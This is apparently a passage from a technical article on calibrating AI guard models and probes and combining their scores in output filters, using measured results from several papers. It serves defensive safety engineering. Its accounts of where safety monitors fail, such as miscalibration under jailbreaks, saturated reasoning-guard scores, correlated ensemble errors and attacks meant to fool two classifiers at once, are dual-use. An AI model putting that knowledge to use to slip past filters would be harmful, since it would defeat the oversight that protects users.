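The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts. With *V* as the share of violations in the whole sample,

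Brier = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*p* − *v*)² − Σ (*n*/*N*)(*v* − *V*)² + *V*(1 − *V*)

The split is exact when all the outputs in a bin have the same score. The first term, called reliability, measures miscalibration, so a small value is good. The second, resolution, measures how much the share of violations differs between bins. The third depends only on the data. For the outputs in the table, the Brier score is 0.002 − 0.128 + 0.25 = 0.124.

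A useless guard that gives every output a score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 on this sample, but its resolution is also 0 and its Brier score is 0.25.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a small decision model, Kev, judged whether documents were relevant to a query. Before fine-tuning, Kev had an ECE of 0.051 but an AUC of only 0.599. Fine-tuning raised the AUC to 0.810, but it also raised the ECE to 0.160. The Brier score was a better measure of the overall change. It fell from 0.245, about what a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, to 0.205.

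The same paper reports an example of the opposite problem. On a dataset of prompt injections (text meant to hijack a model), the smallest Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.968 and an ECE of 0.474. It ranked attacks above harmless prompts very well, but about 92% of the attacks scored below 0.15. A developer can correct these low scores with a few hundred labeled prompts.

### How well calibrated guard models are

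Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement in October 2024, testing nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts (14.4%), and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses (11.4%). Several models assigned 90–100% confidence to most of their verdicts but were wrong more often than that implies.

Jailbreaks made calibration worse, especially on prompts. On a set of attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, ECE averaged about 51% on prompts for the six guards that classify them and 20% on responses for all nine guards. WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on the attack prompts despite an F1 of 92.8%.

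Overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of that 34.9%, because an F1 of 92.8% is only possible if at most 13.4% of the verdicts are wrong. By the paper's formula, the remaining 21 or more points must come from bins where WildGuard's confidence was lower than its accuracy. Because these prompts were attacks, their violation scores were probably too low. A filter with a threshold well above 0.5 could then miss many attacks that WildGuard had labelled correctly.

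Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on responses from Koala, an older chatbot. Some of this spread must be noise, since each group had only 33 to 69 responses. Every guard had an ECE of zero on responses from GPT-4, because the attacks had failed and GPT-4's refusals were easy to classify. A developer who changes the main model should therefore check the guard's calibration again, even if the guard hasn't changed.

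The prompt can also distort a score. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and with unsafe ones. With unsafe prompts, the share of responses labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for their own LLaDA-Guard. A correction based only on the score can't undo this, because a harmless refusal and a real violation may have the same score.

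Calibration had improved somewhat by 2026. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE over seven benchmarks was 0.0875, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 0.0951. WildGuard averaged 0.1091 and the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 0.1384. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks, but it also had the best average Brier score, 0.085.

Lek and colleagues also report the log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the true label), which penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Before averaging, an error made with 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to the log loss but at most 1 to the Brier score. Llama Guard 4 had a middling ECE of 0.127 but a log loss of 1.69, while no other guard's log loss exceeded 0.65.

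ECE values from different papers are hard to compare. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8%, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. The F1 scores also differ (66.1 and 78.8). Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, so the two teams probably handled the "controversial" label differently.

### Three corrections

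The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit *t* by one number, *T*:

p = σ(*t*/*T*)

The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on labelled outputs. A value above 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5. Setting *T* = 2, for example, halves the logit of a 0.99 score from 4.60 to 2.30, which lowers the score to 0.91.

The other two corrections need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input and treats any leaning towards one label as bias. It divides each label's probability by the probability that label had on the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two labels, this amounts to subtracting the blank input's logit, *t*₀:

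p = σ(*t* − *t*₀)

Batch calibration does the same with the average score over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs:

p = σ(*t* − logit(average score))

All three are special cases of Platt scaling, which fits both a multiplier and a constant. Liu and colleagues tried them on their guards, fitting each temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and applying it to all the others. Averaging their results over the guards gives this picture:

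| Correction | Average ECE on prompts | Guards improved | Average ECE on responses | Guards improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | | 21.3% | |
| Temperature | 20.5% | 4 of 6 | 19.8% | 8 of 9 |
| Contextual | 21.5% | 5 of 6 | 26.4% | 2 of 9 |
| Batch | 25.7% | 0 of 6 | 21.4% | 5 of 9 |

Contextual calibration is risky for an output filter. Llama Guard 2 sensibly gave a blank prompt and response a 0.8% probability of being unsafe. Contextual calibration treats this low probability as a bias and adds 4.82 to every logit, which turns a score of 0.10 into 0.93. The method can still score very well on benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts. It cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% or less on the two sets of this kind, but nearly doubled it, from 19.8% to 39.0%, on ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe.

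Batch calibration assumes that a typical batch leans towards neither label. In live traffic almost every output is permitted, so the average score should be low. If the average were 0.001, the method would add 6.91 to every logit, raising an ordinary output's score from 0.001 to 0.5.

Temperature scaling is safer, but how much it helps depends on where the labels come from. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, pooled seven benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on half the items and tested it on the other half. This cut the calibration error of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues applied temperatures fitted on one benchmark to another and reduced calibration error by a point or two. When they refitted the original Llama Guard's temperature on 100 prompts from the same source as the test set, its ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0%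 for the temperature from XSTest. A hundred labelled examples from the filter's own traffic may well improve calibration more than a large public benchmark would.

Temperature scaling also can't correct a guard that is biased toward one label. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the benign items. Dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign, so those items would still score above 0.5 at any temperature. Platt scaling could move them below 0.5 because it adds a constant to the logit.

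### What a correction can't change

Dividing every logit by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change how the outputs are ranked. Thresholds on the new score can therefore flag the same sets of outputs as thresholds on the old one, so the ROC curve stays the same. If a guard catches 40% of violations at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it still catches 40% at that rate after any of the three corrections.

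Temperature scaling changes the effect of a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a filter blocks an output with a score of 0.95, but a temperature of 2 lowers that score to 0.81, so the filter releases the output. A developer who recalibrates a live filter without adjusting the threshold will change how many outputs it blocks.

The argument applies only to a single score computed from two labels. With three labels, as in Qwen3Guard, temperature scaling can change the order of the outputs, because it also changes how the remaining probability is split between the other two labels. Recalibrating each member of an ensemble separately can also change how the combined score orders the outputs.

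### Calibration during training

Pham and colleagues built calibration into the training of UniGuard, a fine-tuned version of the smallest Qwen3Guard. They took 1,000 safety cases and wrote each one in up to five formats, including a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. A guard that understands a case should recognize it in every format. For each version, training compares the guard's confidence in its verdict, *c*, with the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case, *r*. It then adds a penalty:

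0.2 · max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)²

If the guard is 95% confident on one version but assigns only 60% probability to the correct label on the others, the penalty is 0.018. In the reverse case the penalty is half as large, because overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence in a filter that acts without human review.

The team then tested the guard on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in its training data. ATBench consists of agent logs, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with written policies, and DynaBench pairs conversations with written policies. Thermometer, one of the alternatives, is a small extra model that predicts the right temperature.

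| Calibration method | ECE on ATBench | ECE on PolicyGuardBench | ECE on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6% | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| Thermometer | 9.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Training penalty | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

The penalty also made thresholds carry over better to new benchmarks. Pham and colleagues set a confidence cut-off at which the guard classified at least 80% of the development cases by itself. At the same cut-off, it classified 73–78% of cases on the new benchmarks by itself, compared with only 34–42% without the penalty. The guard was still often wrong, with F1 scores between 65 and 75, and its average ECE on ordinary prompts and responses was almost the same as that of the original Qwen3Guard. The method seems most useful for a filter that has to handle unfamiliar formats.

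### Why reasoning guards give saturated scores

A guard's written reasoning usually determines the verdict before the guard generates the label token, so if the reasoning is wrong, the guard will give the wrong label a probability close to 1.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) cut a model's reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe" there. For one harmless prompt, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. It also rose steadily when averaged over many false positives.

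The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy but cut its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Recall at that rate was zero on two of the nine benchmarks, because so many harmless items scored as high as the harmful ones. A blocking filter needs an even lower false-positive rate, 0.1%.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same in a reasoning guard for text and images. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and at a 1% false-positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's ResponseGuard, which gives a label without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. The paper tested only one reasoning guard, and the two guards were built on different base models. An earlier paper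 by Na, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), held the base model fixed and found that reasoning did not measurably improve accuracy. The reasoning guard overturned its initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs.

Sampling the reasoning several times and counting the "unsafe" verdicts would give intermediate scores, but probably not many, because two samples for the same text led to the same verdict 97.5% of the time in Na's test. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better. When Chegini and colleagues did this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, its recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Even so, the models they tested generally had higher recall at that rate with reasoning switched off.

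Some of the saturation can come from rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to 1. Computing and storing the logit in 32 bits avoids this loss.

A guard can also state its confidence as a number in its answer. Hu found these numbers better calibrated than token probabilities for every model tested. But their recall is much lower under a strict false-positive limit. Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B with reasoning switched off and measured an average recall of 10.0% from stated confidence and 30.6% from token probabilities, both at a 1% false-positive rate. This is again probably because stated confidence takes only a few distinct values.

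### Correcting for prevalence

The benchmarks in these studies contain far more violations than live traffic does. Liu and colleagues used four response benchmarks, of which three were 45% to 55% harmful and the fourth was 17%. Scores calibrated on such data therefore need the same kind of correction for prevalence as a Platt-scaled reward.

For labelled data with any share of violations, the formula is:

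live logit = *t* + logit(live prevalence) − logit(prevalence in the labelled data)

The last term is 0 on balanced data. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.95 then has a live logit of 2.94 − 9.21 = −6.27, or a probability of about 0.2%.

| Score calibrated on balanced data | Probability if 1% are violations | Probability if 0.01% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 0.2% |
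| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

At the lower prevalence, an output needs a balanced score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being a violation. A balanced test set of 1,000 items is too small to show whether a guard's score of 0.9999 is accurate, because that requires distinguishing one error in 10,000 from one in 1,000. Any error in the estimated prevalence also carries over into the corrected odds. If violations are three times as common as the developer thinks, the true odds are three times the corrected odds.

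The formula assumes that permitted outputs and violations each look the same in the benchmark as in live traffic. This is doubtful, because benchmark designers deliberately include harmless items that look harmful. Ordinary permitted outputs get high scores less often than these items do, so a high-scoring live output may be more likely to be a violation than the formula predicts.

### Errors where the filter blocks

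An average over all traffic barely reflects errors on the few outputs that a filter blocks. In the earlier example of a million exchanges with 100 violations, the filter flags 90 violations and 1,000 permitted outputs. If every flagged output has a score of 0.99 and every other output has a score near zero, the flagged outputs' scores are too high by 91 percentage points, because only 8% of those outputs are violations. But flagged outputs make up only 0.11% of the traffic, so the ECE is just 0.1%.

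The Brier score is no better a guide here. The filter has a Brier score of about 0.00099. A useless guard that gives every output a score of 0.0001 has a Brier score of about 0.0001, roughly a tenth of the filter's, because it is perfectly calibrated and nearly all outputs are permitted. If the developer corrects the flagged outputs' score from 0.99 to 0.08, the filter's Brier score falls to about 0.00009, slightly below the useless guard's, even though the filter still flags exactly the same outputs.

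Messoudi and Mansar give an identity that explains the gap. They prove it for the outputs below a threshold, but it holds equally for those above:

share of violations = average score + average calibration error

Both averages cover only the outputs on one side of the threshold. The calibration error on that side can be as large as the overall ECE divided by the share of outputs there. In the example, this is 0.00099/0.00109, or 0.91, so the error among the blocked outputs could be as large as 91 percentage points even though the overall ECE is about 0.1%.

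Computing the ECE separately for each true label can reveal this kind of problem on a benchmark. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest overall ECE in the ranking but missed 54% of the harmful items.

Bins of equal width also hide errors near 1. With 15 bins, as Liu and colleagues used, the top bin runs from 0.93 to 1. Balanced scores of 0.94 and 0.9999 both fall in it, but at a prevalence of 0.01% they correspond to probabilities of 0.16% and 50%. Bins of equal width on the logit scale separate such scores.

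High scores take the least work to check because few outputs receive them. If reviewers label a random sample of 300 of the 1,090 flagged outputs and find 25 violations, the true share of violations among flagged outputs is probably between 5% and 12%. That range is narrow enough to show that a score of 0.99 is far too high as a probability of violation.

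## Combining several scores into one

Suppose half of all outputs are violations, and a probe gives one output a 0.99 probability of being a violation while a guard model gives it 0.40. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 may or may not block this output, depending on how it combines the two probabilities.

| Rule | Combined score | Decision at 0.8 | When the rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member may veto | 0.99 (the highest) | Block | Members look for different kinds of violation |
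| All members must agree | 0.40 (the lowest) | Release | False flags are costly and every member can detect every kind of violation |
| Majority vote | one of two | Tie | Three or more similar members that return only verdicts |
| Average of probabilities | 0.695 | Release | Members are noisy readings of the same evidence |
| Average of logits | 0.89 | Block | Members share much of their evidence, and confident scores should count for more |
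| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | 0.985 | Block | Members have independent evidence |
| Logistic regression on the logits | depends on the fitted weights | | The developer has enough labelled outputs |

The probe's score of 0.99 and the guard's score of 0.40 have logits of 4.60 and −0.41. The average of the logits is 2.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89, and their sum is 4.19, which corresponds to 0.985. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying odds, and the probe's odds of 99 to 1 multiplied by the guard's odds of 2 to 3 are 66 to 1. The guard's 0.40 is weak evidence that the output is permitted, so adding its logit lowers the probe's 0.99 only slightly.

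### Vetoes and votes

If any member can block an output, the members' false positives add up. If five independent members each wrongly flag 0.1% of permitted outputs, the filter wrongly blocks 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5% of them. To get back to 0.1%, the developer has to lower each member's false positive rate to 0.02%, which reduces recall.

That calculation is too pessimistic if the members tend to flag the same harmless outputs. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that splitting the false-positive budget among the members then leaves part of it unused. The alternative is to put all the scores on a common scale and use real permitted outputs to set one threshold on the highest score. The paper compared this and other rules with its original veto rule and concluded that splitting the budget was the main reason its detector caught fewer attacks than expected from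 its AUC.

Requiring all members to agree has the opposite effect. Five independent members with 60% recall each would all flag only 8% of violations. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classifies speakers at council meetings, shows the usual pattern on real data. Among the combinations it tested, the highest precision (0.930) came from one that required two classifiers to agree, the highest recall (0.854) from one that accepted a positive from either of two, and the best F1 (0.832) from a majority vote.

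Comparing the rules at fixed member thresholds is a little unfair, though, because a stricter rule lets each member use a looser threshold. The next table compares the rules at the same total false-positive rate of 0.1%. It assumes five independent members, each with an AUC of 0.96, whose scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Rule | False-positive rate of each member | Recall of each member | Recall of the filter |
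|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 0.1% | 28% | 28% |
| Any of five may veto | 0.02% | 15% | 55% |
| All five must agree | 25% | 97% | 84% |
| Three of five must agree | 4.8% | 80% | 94% |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | no separate threshold | | 99% |

The voting rules do worse than the sum because they ignore how far each score is from its threshold. Real ensemble members won't do this well, because they share errors. If each pair of the five scores had a correlation of 0.5, even the best rule would reach only 55% recall.

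The ranking would also change if the members had different specialities. Suppose each of five members catches 90% of a different kind of violation and nothing else. A veto would catch 90% of all violations, while a majority vote would catch none.

Some detectors hold a vote among many weak members. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) does this with classifiers on different layers of one model. If each of *n* members has a false-positive rate of at most β, and a share *q* of them must agree, the paper's bound on the combined rate is

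false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2*n*(*q* − β)²)

With β at 10% and a simple majority, the bound falls below 0.1% at 22 members. But it assumes that the members err almost independently, which is doubtful for layers that process the same text. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a formula for correlated errors. If every member is right 90% of the time and the correlation behind their errors is 0.5, the error of a majority vote never falls below about 3.5%, however many members the developer adds.

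Members also have to be fairly reliable before voting helps much. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often language-model judges change their verdicts on clear cases without good reason. If three judges each do so independently with probability *u*, their majority does so with probability at most 3*u*². The paper's judges averaged below 0.35. At 0.35, the bound is 0.37, which doesn't guarantee an improvement, although the exact probability under independence is 0.28.

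### The best rule for a fixed false-positive rate

A filter with several scores could flag any set of score combinations. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which set is best. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) states the problem as a constrained maximization, which for a filter reads

maximize P(flag | violation) subject to P(flag | permitted) ≤ α

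where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. Let *f*₁(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) be how often violations receive a particular combination of scores, and *f*₀(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) how often permitted outputs receive it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma says that the best filter flags an output when

Λ = *f*₁(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) / *f*₀(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) ≥ *c*

with *c* set so that the false-positive rate equals α. Λ is called the likelihood ratio. In words, no other rule based on the same scores has a higher recall at that false-positive rate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, adds that moving the threshold on Λ from one extreme to the other traces out the best possible ROC curve.

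The filter can flag only a limited share of permitted outputs, so it should flag the combinations of scores that catch the most violations per false positive. Suppose it flags some combinations with Λ = 5 and releases others with Λ = 50. The developer could release enough of the first kind to lower the false-positive rate by 0.01 percentage points, then flag enough of the second kind to bring it back to where it was. Recall would rise by (50 − 5) × 0.01%, or 0.45 percentage points. Such swaps are possible until every flagged combination has a higher Λ than every released one.

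*Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that any increasing function of the likelihood ratio Λ works equally well, because only the ranking of the outputs matters. One such function is the probability of violation given all the scores, since the odds of violation given those scores are Λ times the prior odds.

In practice, nobody knows *f*₁ and *f*₀. Sorting five scores into ten bins each gives 100,000 combinations, and a few thousand labelled outputs would leave most of them empty. The practical rules all approximate Λ with less data.

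### Adding evidence and counting it twice

The most convenient approximation is to assume that the members are independent given the label. This means that among violations, one member's score doesn't help to predict another's, and the same holds among permitted outputs. Each joint frequency is then a product of separate frequencies, and taking the logarithm of Λ turns the product into a sum:

log Λ = log(*f*₁(*s*₁)/*f*₀(*s*₁)) + … + log(*f*₁(*s*ₖ)/*f*₀(*s*ₖ))

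If a member gives a calibrated probability *p*, its term in this sum is logit(*p*) − logit(π), where π is the prevalence for which it was calibrated. The combined logit is therefore

logit(π) + Σ (logit(*p*ᵢ) − logit(π))

At an even prior, logit(π) is zero and the formula just adds the members' logits. At a realistic prevalence, leaving out π makes the combined probability far too low. Suppose that 0.01% of outputs are violations and two members, calibrated on live traffic, each give an output a 1% probability. Each has raised the odds about a hundredfold, so two independent members raise them about ten thousandfold, to a probability of roughly 50%. Adding the raw logits gives −9.19, a probability of 0.01%, which is no higher than the base rate. The mistake shifts every output's logit by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but a threshold stated as a probability no longer matches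 the actual probability of a violation.

Independence is a strong assumption for members that score the same text. They all tend to give an obvious violation a high score, and they can all give a harmless chemistry question a high score for the same bad reason. Summing their log-odds then counts the same evidence more than once. In the extreme case of two identical guards that both give 0.95, the log-odds sum to 5.89, which is a probability of 0.997, even though the second guard adds no information.

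Double counting can also change the decision. Suppose two identical guards give an output 0.20 and an independent probe gives it 0.95. The odds are 19 to 1 from the probe and 1 to 4 from each guard. Counting the guards once gives combined odds of 4.75 to 1, or 0.83, which is above a threshold of 0.8. Counting them twice gives about 1.19 to 1, or 0.54, and the filter releases the output. A developer may add three more versions of the same guard as extra caution, but in a sum they mainly reduce the probe's influence.

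Averaging the logits avoids the inflated confidence, because two identical members then give the same result as one. But the duplicate guard still counts twice, because the average of the three logits is their sum divided by three and so ranks outputs exactly as the sum does.

### Why an average needs recalibration

A very confident member affects an average of logits more than an average of probabilities. With two members and a threshold of 0.8, averaging probabilities means that a member that gives 0.9999 can't get an output blocked unless the other gives at least 0.60. If the other gives 0.40, raising the first member's score from 0.99 to 0.9999 moves the average probability from 0.695 to 0.700, while averaging the logits and converting back to a probability moves the result from 0.89 to 0.99. When violations are rare, a filter has to tell 0.99 from 0.9999, and averaging probabilities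 loses much of that difference. But averaging logits also lets one member's unjustified 0.0001 cancel another's 0.9999. Limiting each logit to a range the developer has been able to check keeps one bad score from determining the result.

Averaged probabilities are also miscalibrated, even if each member is perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved this in *Combining probability forecasts* for any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts. Suppose two members with independent errors score the same 1,000 outputs, half of them violations. Each gives 0.9 to 90% of the violations and 10% of the permitted outputs, and 0.1 to the rest. Both members will give 0.9 to about 410 outputs, and about 405 of those (99%) will be violations, but their average score will still be 0.9.

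| Scores | Outputs | Violations | Average score | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.9 | 410 | 405 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| One 0.9, one 0.1 | 180 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both 0.1 | 410 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.012 |

When two ensemble members are each calibrated, 90% of the outputs that each one scores at 0.9 are violations. If both score the same output at 0.9, the second score is further evidence of a violation, but the average stays at 0.9.

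A calibrated score's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so when the members are calibrated, the covariance of their average with the outcome equals the average of their variances. The variance of the average is smaller than that unless the members always give the same score. The average is therefore underconfident, and regressing the outcome on it gives a slope above 1, whereas a calibrated score would have a slope of 1. In the example the slope is 0.16/0.131, or 1.22. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* reports that this underconfidence grows as the members' forecasts differ more.

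*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves that if all the members and their average are calibrated in their top predictions, the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member. An ensemble that gains accuracy from averaging calibrated members should therefore be expected to need recalibration.

The correction that Ranjan and Gneiting propose passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, an S-shaped or bow-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

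*p* = *B*(*w*·*p*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*p*₂; α, β)

The developer fits *w*, α and β to labelled outputs (here α is a shape parameter, not the false-positive limit). With α = β = 1 the curve is a straight line and leaves the average unchanged. With α = β = 2 the curve turns 0.9 into 0.972, and with α = β = 3 into 0.991, so the right setting for the example lies between them. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that forecasters use this method less than plain averaging. Platt scaling on the logit of the combined score has a similar effect with two parameters, and the developer will probably already have code for it.

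*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) sets out several ways to calibrate an ensemble of neural networks: calibrate the members before combining them, calibrate the combined score, do both, or fit everything jointly. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) warns that overconfident members can dominate a plain average, but calibrating its image classifiers first made little difference, perhaps because they were only slightly underconfident. Guard models vary far more. A reasoning guard that gives almost everything 0.0001 or 0.9999 has logits of about ±9.2, so in a logit average it will outweigh a probe whose logits run from −4 to 4, even if the probe is more accurate. For a filter it therefore seems safer to calibrate each member, combine them and then recalibrate the result.

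A developer who only needs one threshold at a measured false-positive rate can skip the last step. It is necessary if someone will read the combined score as a probability or weigh it against the consequences of an error.

### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression can learn from labelled outputs how much each member should count. This is known as stacking. With *t*ᵢ as the logit of member *i*, the model is

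logit(*p*) = *b* + *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*t*ₖ

If every weight is 1/*k* and *b* is zero, this is the logit average. If every weight is 1, it is the sum, with *b* taking care of the prior. Fitting usually puts the weights somewhere between these. For equally good members whose scores follow bell curves of equal width with a correlation of ρ, the best weight has a simple form:

*w* = 1 / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

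Independent members get a weight of 1 and identical ones get 1/*k*. If the probe and the guard from the opening example had a correlation of 0.5, each would get a weight of 2/3, and the combined probability would be 0.94, between the 0.89 from averaging the logits and the 0.985 from summing them. The regression also gives weaker members less weight and splits the weight between duplicates, which solves the problem of the two identical guards. Sometimes it gives a member a negative weight. That can be statistically correct, but the filter then becomes less likely to block as that member's score rises, so most developers would do better to keep the weights at zero or above.

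Equal weights can be a poor choice for a panel of language-model judges. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of chatbots, found that the judges' disagreements followed a pattern, and argues against averaging when one judge is an outlier on the most serious safety cases. It also cites a study of psychosis safety in which the best single judge agreed with clinicians slightly better than the jury did (κ = 0.75 against 0.74, where κ is agreement beyond chance). An outlier may be the only judge that is right or the only one that is wrong, and labels are needed to find out which.

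The regression has to be fitted on labeled outputs that the members were not trained on. A guard is more accurate on its own training examples than on new ones, so the regression would otherwise give it too much weight. When labels are scarce, a developer can split the labeled outputs into parts, train the members on all but one part, use them to score the part left out, and repeat until every output has a score from members that were not trained on it. *Gate AI* (2026), the developers' report on a prompt-injection detector with several classifiers, set its single threshold on such scores. The final test should use outputs that were not used for either training or fitting. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) chose both the relative weight of its prompt and response classifiers and its threshold on validation data, then left them unchanged for every test.

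Stacking makes it easy to add a reward model. Platt scaling puts the reward on the logit scale, where the reward of −4 in the earlier example became 1.5. If the scaling used a balanced sample, this is also the log-likelihood ratio. Adding it to the probe's 4.60 and the guard's −0.41 gives 5.69, or a probability of 0.997, if the three are independent. A developer who is already fitting a regression can add the raw reward as another input, since the regression will find its scale and sign. It is still better to subtract the reward of a standard refusal first. Averaging a raw reward with probabilities doesn't work, because a reward of −4 would outweigh any score between 0 and 1 and pull the average in the wrong direction.

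A trust score must be converted to a probability of violation before it is added to other scores. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a model to estimate the probability *c* that a guard's verdict is right, without access to the guard's internals. This estimate can provide a score for a guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of violation is *c* when the verdict is "unsafe" and 1 − *c* when it is "safe", provided that *c* is calibrated separately for each verdict. This probability should replace the guard's own score in the sum, because including both would count the guard twice. The estimates are still rough. With Qwen3Guard, about 36% of verdicts could be accepted without further checks at an error rate of 10%.

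The weights can also vary from one text to the next. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes several paraphrases of a social-media post, and several detectors score each version. A detector whose scores vary between paraphrases gets less weight, and so does a paraphrase on which the detectors disagree. A small neural network trained on attacks then adjusts these initial weights. The method made detection of hate speech, rumours and extremist posts more accurate under attack. In a chatbot's filter, it would multiply the compute needed for each output, and a long answer is much harder to paraphrase faithfully than a post.

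### A probe and a guard model together

The most relevant test of combined scores for output filtering comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. They collected about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed exchanges to the classifiers' training data. The team compared a probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with two guard models, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. For each pair they averaged the logits:

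*z* = α*z*₁ + (1 − α)*z*₂

To compare them at equal false-positive rates, they then set each individual classifier and each pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and measured how many successful attacks each missed.

The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks through, almost matching the small guard. The probe and the small guard together did substantially better than either alone. They also did better than the two guards together, which took more compute but improved only modestly on each guard alone. This is probably because the probe's ranking of the attacks was less correlated with the small guard's than the two guards' rankings were with each other.

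The team chose α separately for each pair to minimize successful attacks on the test set itself. This biases the results in favor of the pairs, because setting α to 0 or 1 uses only one member, so a tuned pair can never do worse than either member on that test. The bias is probably small, because the team tuned only one number on thousands of exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well as the best α for the pair combining the probe and the small guard. The production filter, described in a later section, also uses nearly equal weights. A bigger limitation is the fixed collection of attacks, which doesn't test how well a pair resists someone trying to fool both members at once. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which a threshold set on ordinary chat wouldn't correct.

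Two other results support this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used a language model to decide the 8% of cases in which a probe's score was not extreme, and found a lower error rate than with either alone, though with wide error bars. In their earlier work on prompts, Cunningham and colleagues found that screening with a weak classifier first could slightly improve on their strongest classifier, without any averaging. The filter then blocks only what both classifiers flag, so it is an "all must agree" rule in which the first classifier flags very readily. They think the weak classifier removed many of the strong one's false positives but few of its correct flags.

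### From Aegis to specialist guards

An early guard ensemble learned its weights while in use. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, a paper from Nvidia, trained several guards on the same data, including two versions of Llama Guard that differed in how they treated ambiguous content. One counted it as unsafe and the other as safe. Every guard starts with a weight of 1. For each text, the system picks one guard at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its verdict. Feedback then arrives from a reviewer or a stronger model, and each guard's weight changes to

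new weight = old weight × exp(−η · loss)

If η is 0.05 and a wrong verdict has a loss of 1, each mistake reduces a guard's weight by about 5%. A guard that has made 20 more mistakes than another has 37% of the other's weight.

This method is appealing because its guarantee holds for any sequence of texts. With *K* guards and *T* texts, the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best single guard by at most on the order of √(*T* log *K*). The bound on excess mistakes per text is therefore ten times smaller after 10,000 texts than after 100. But because the method picks one guard's verdict for each text, it can't use the extra information that two guards provide together, which is the main reason for having an ensemble.

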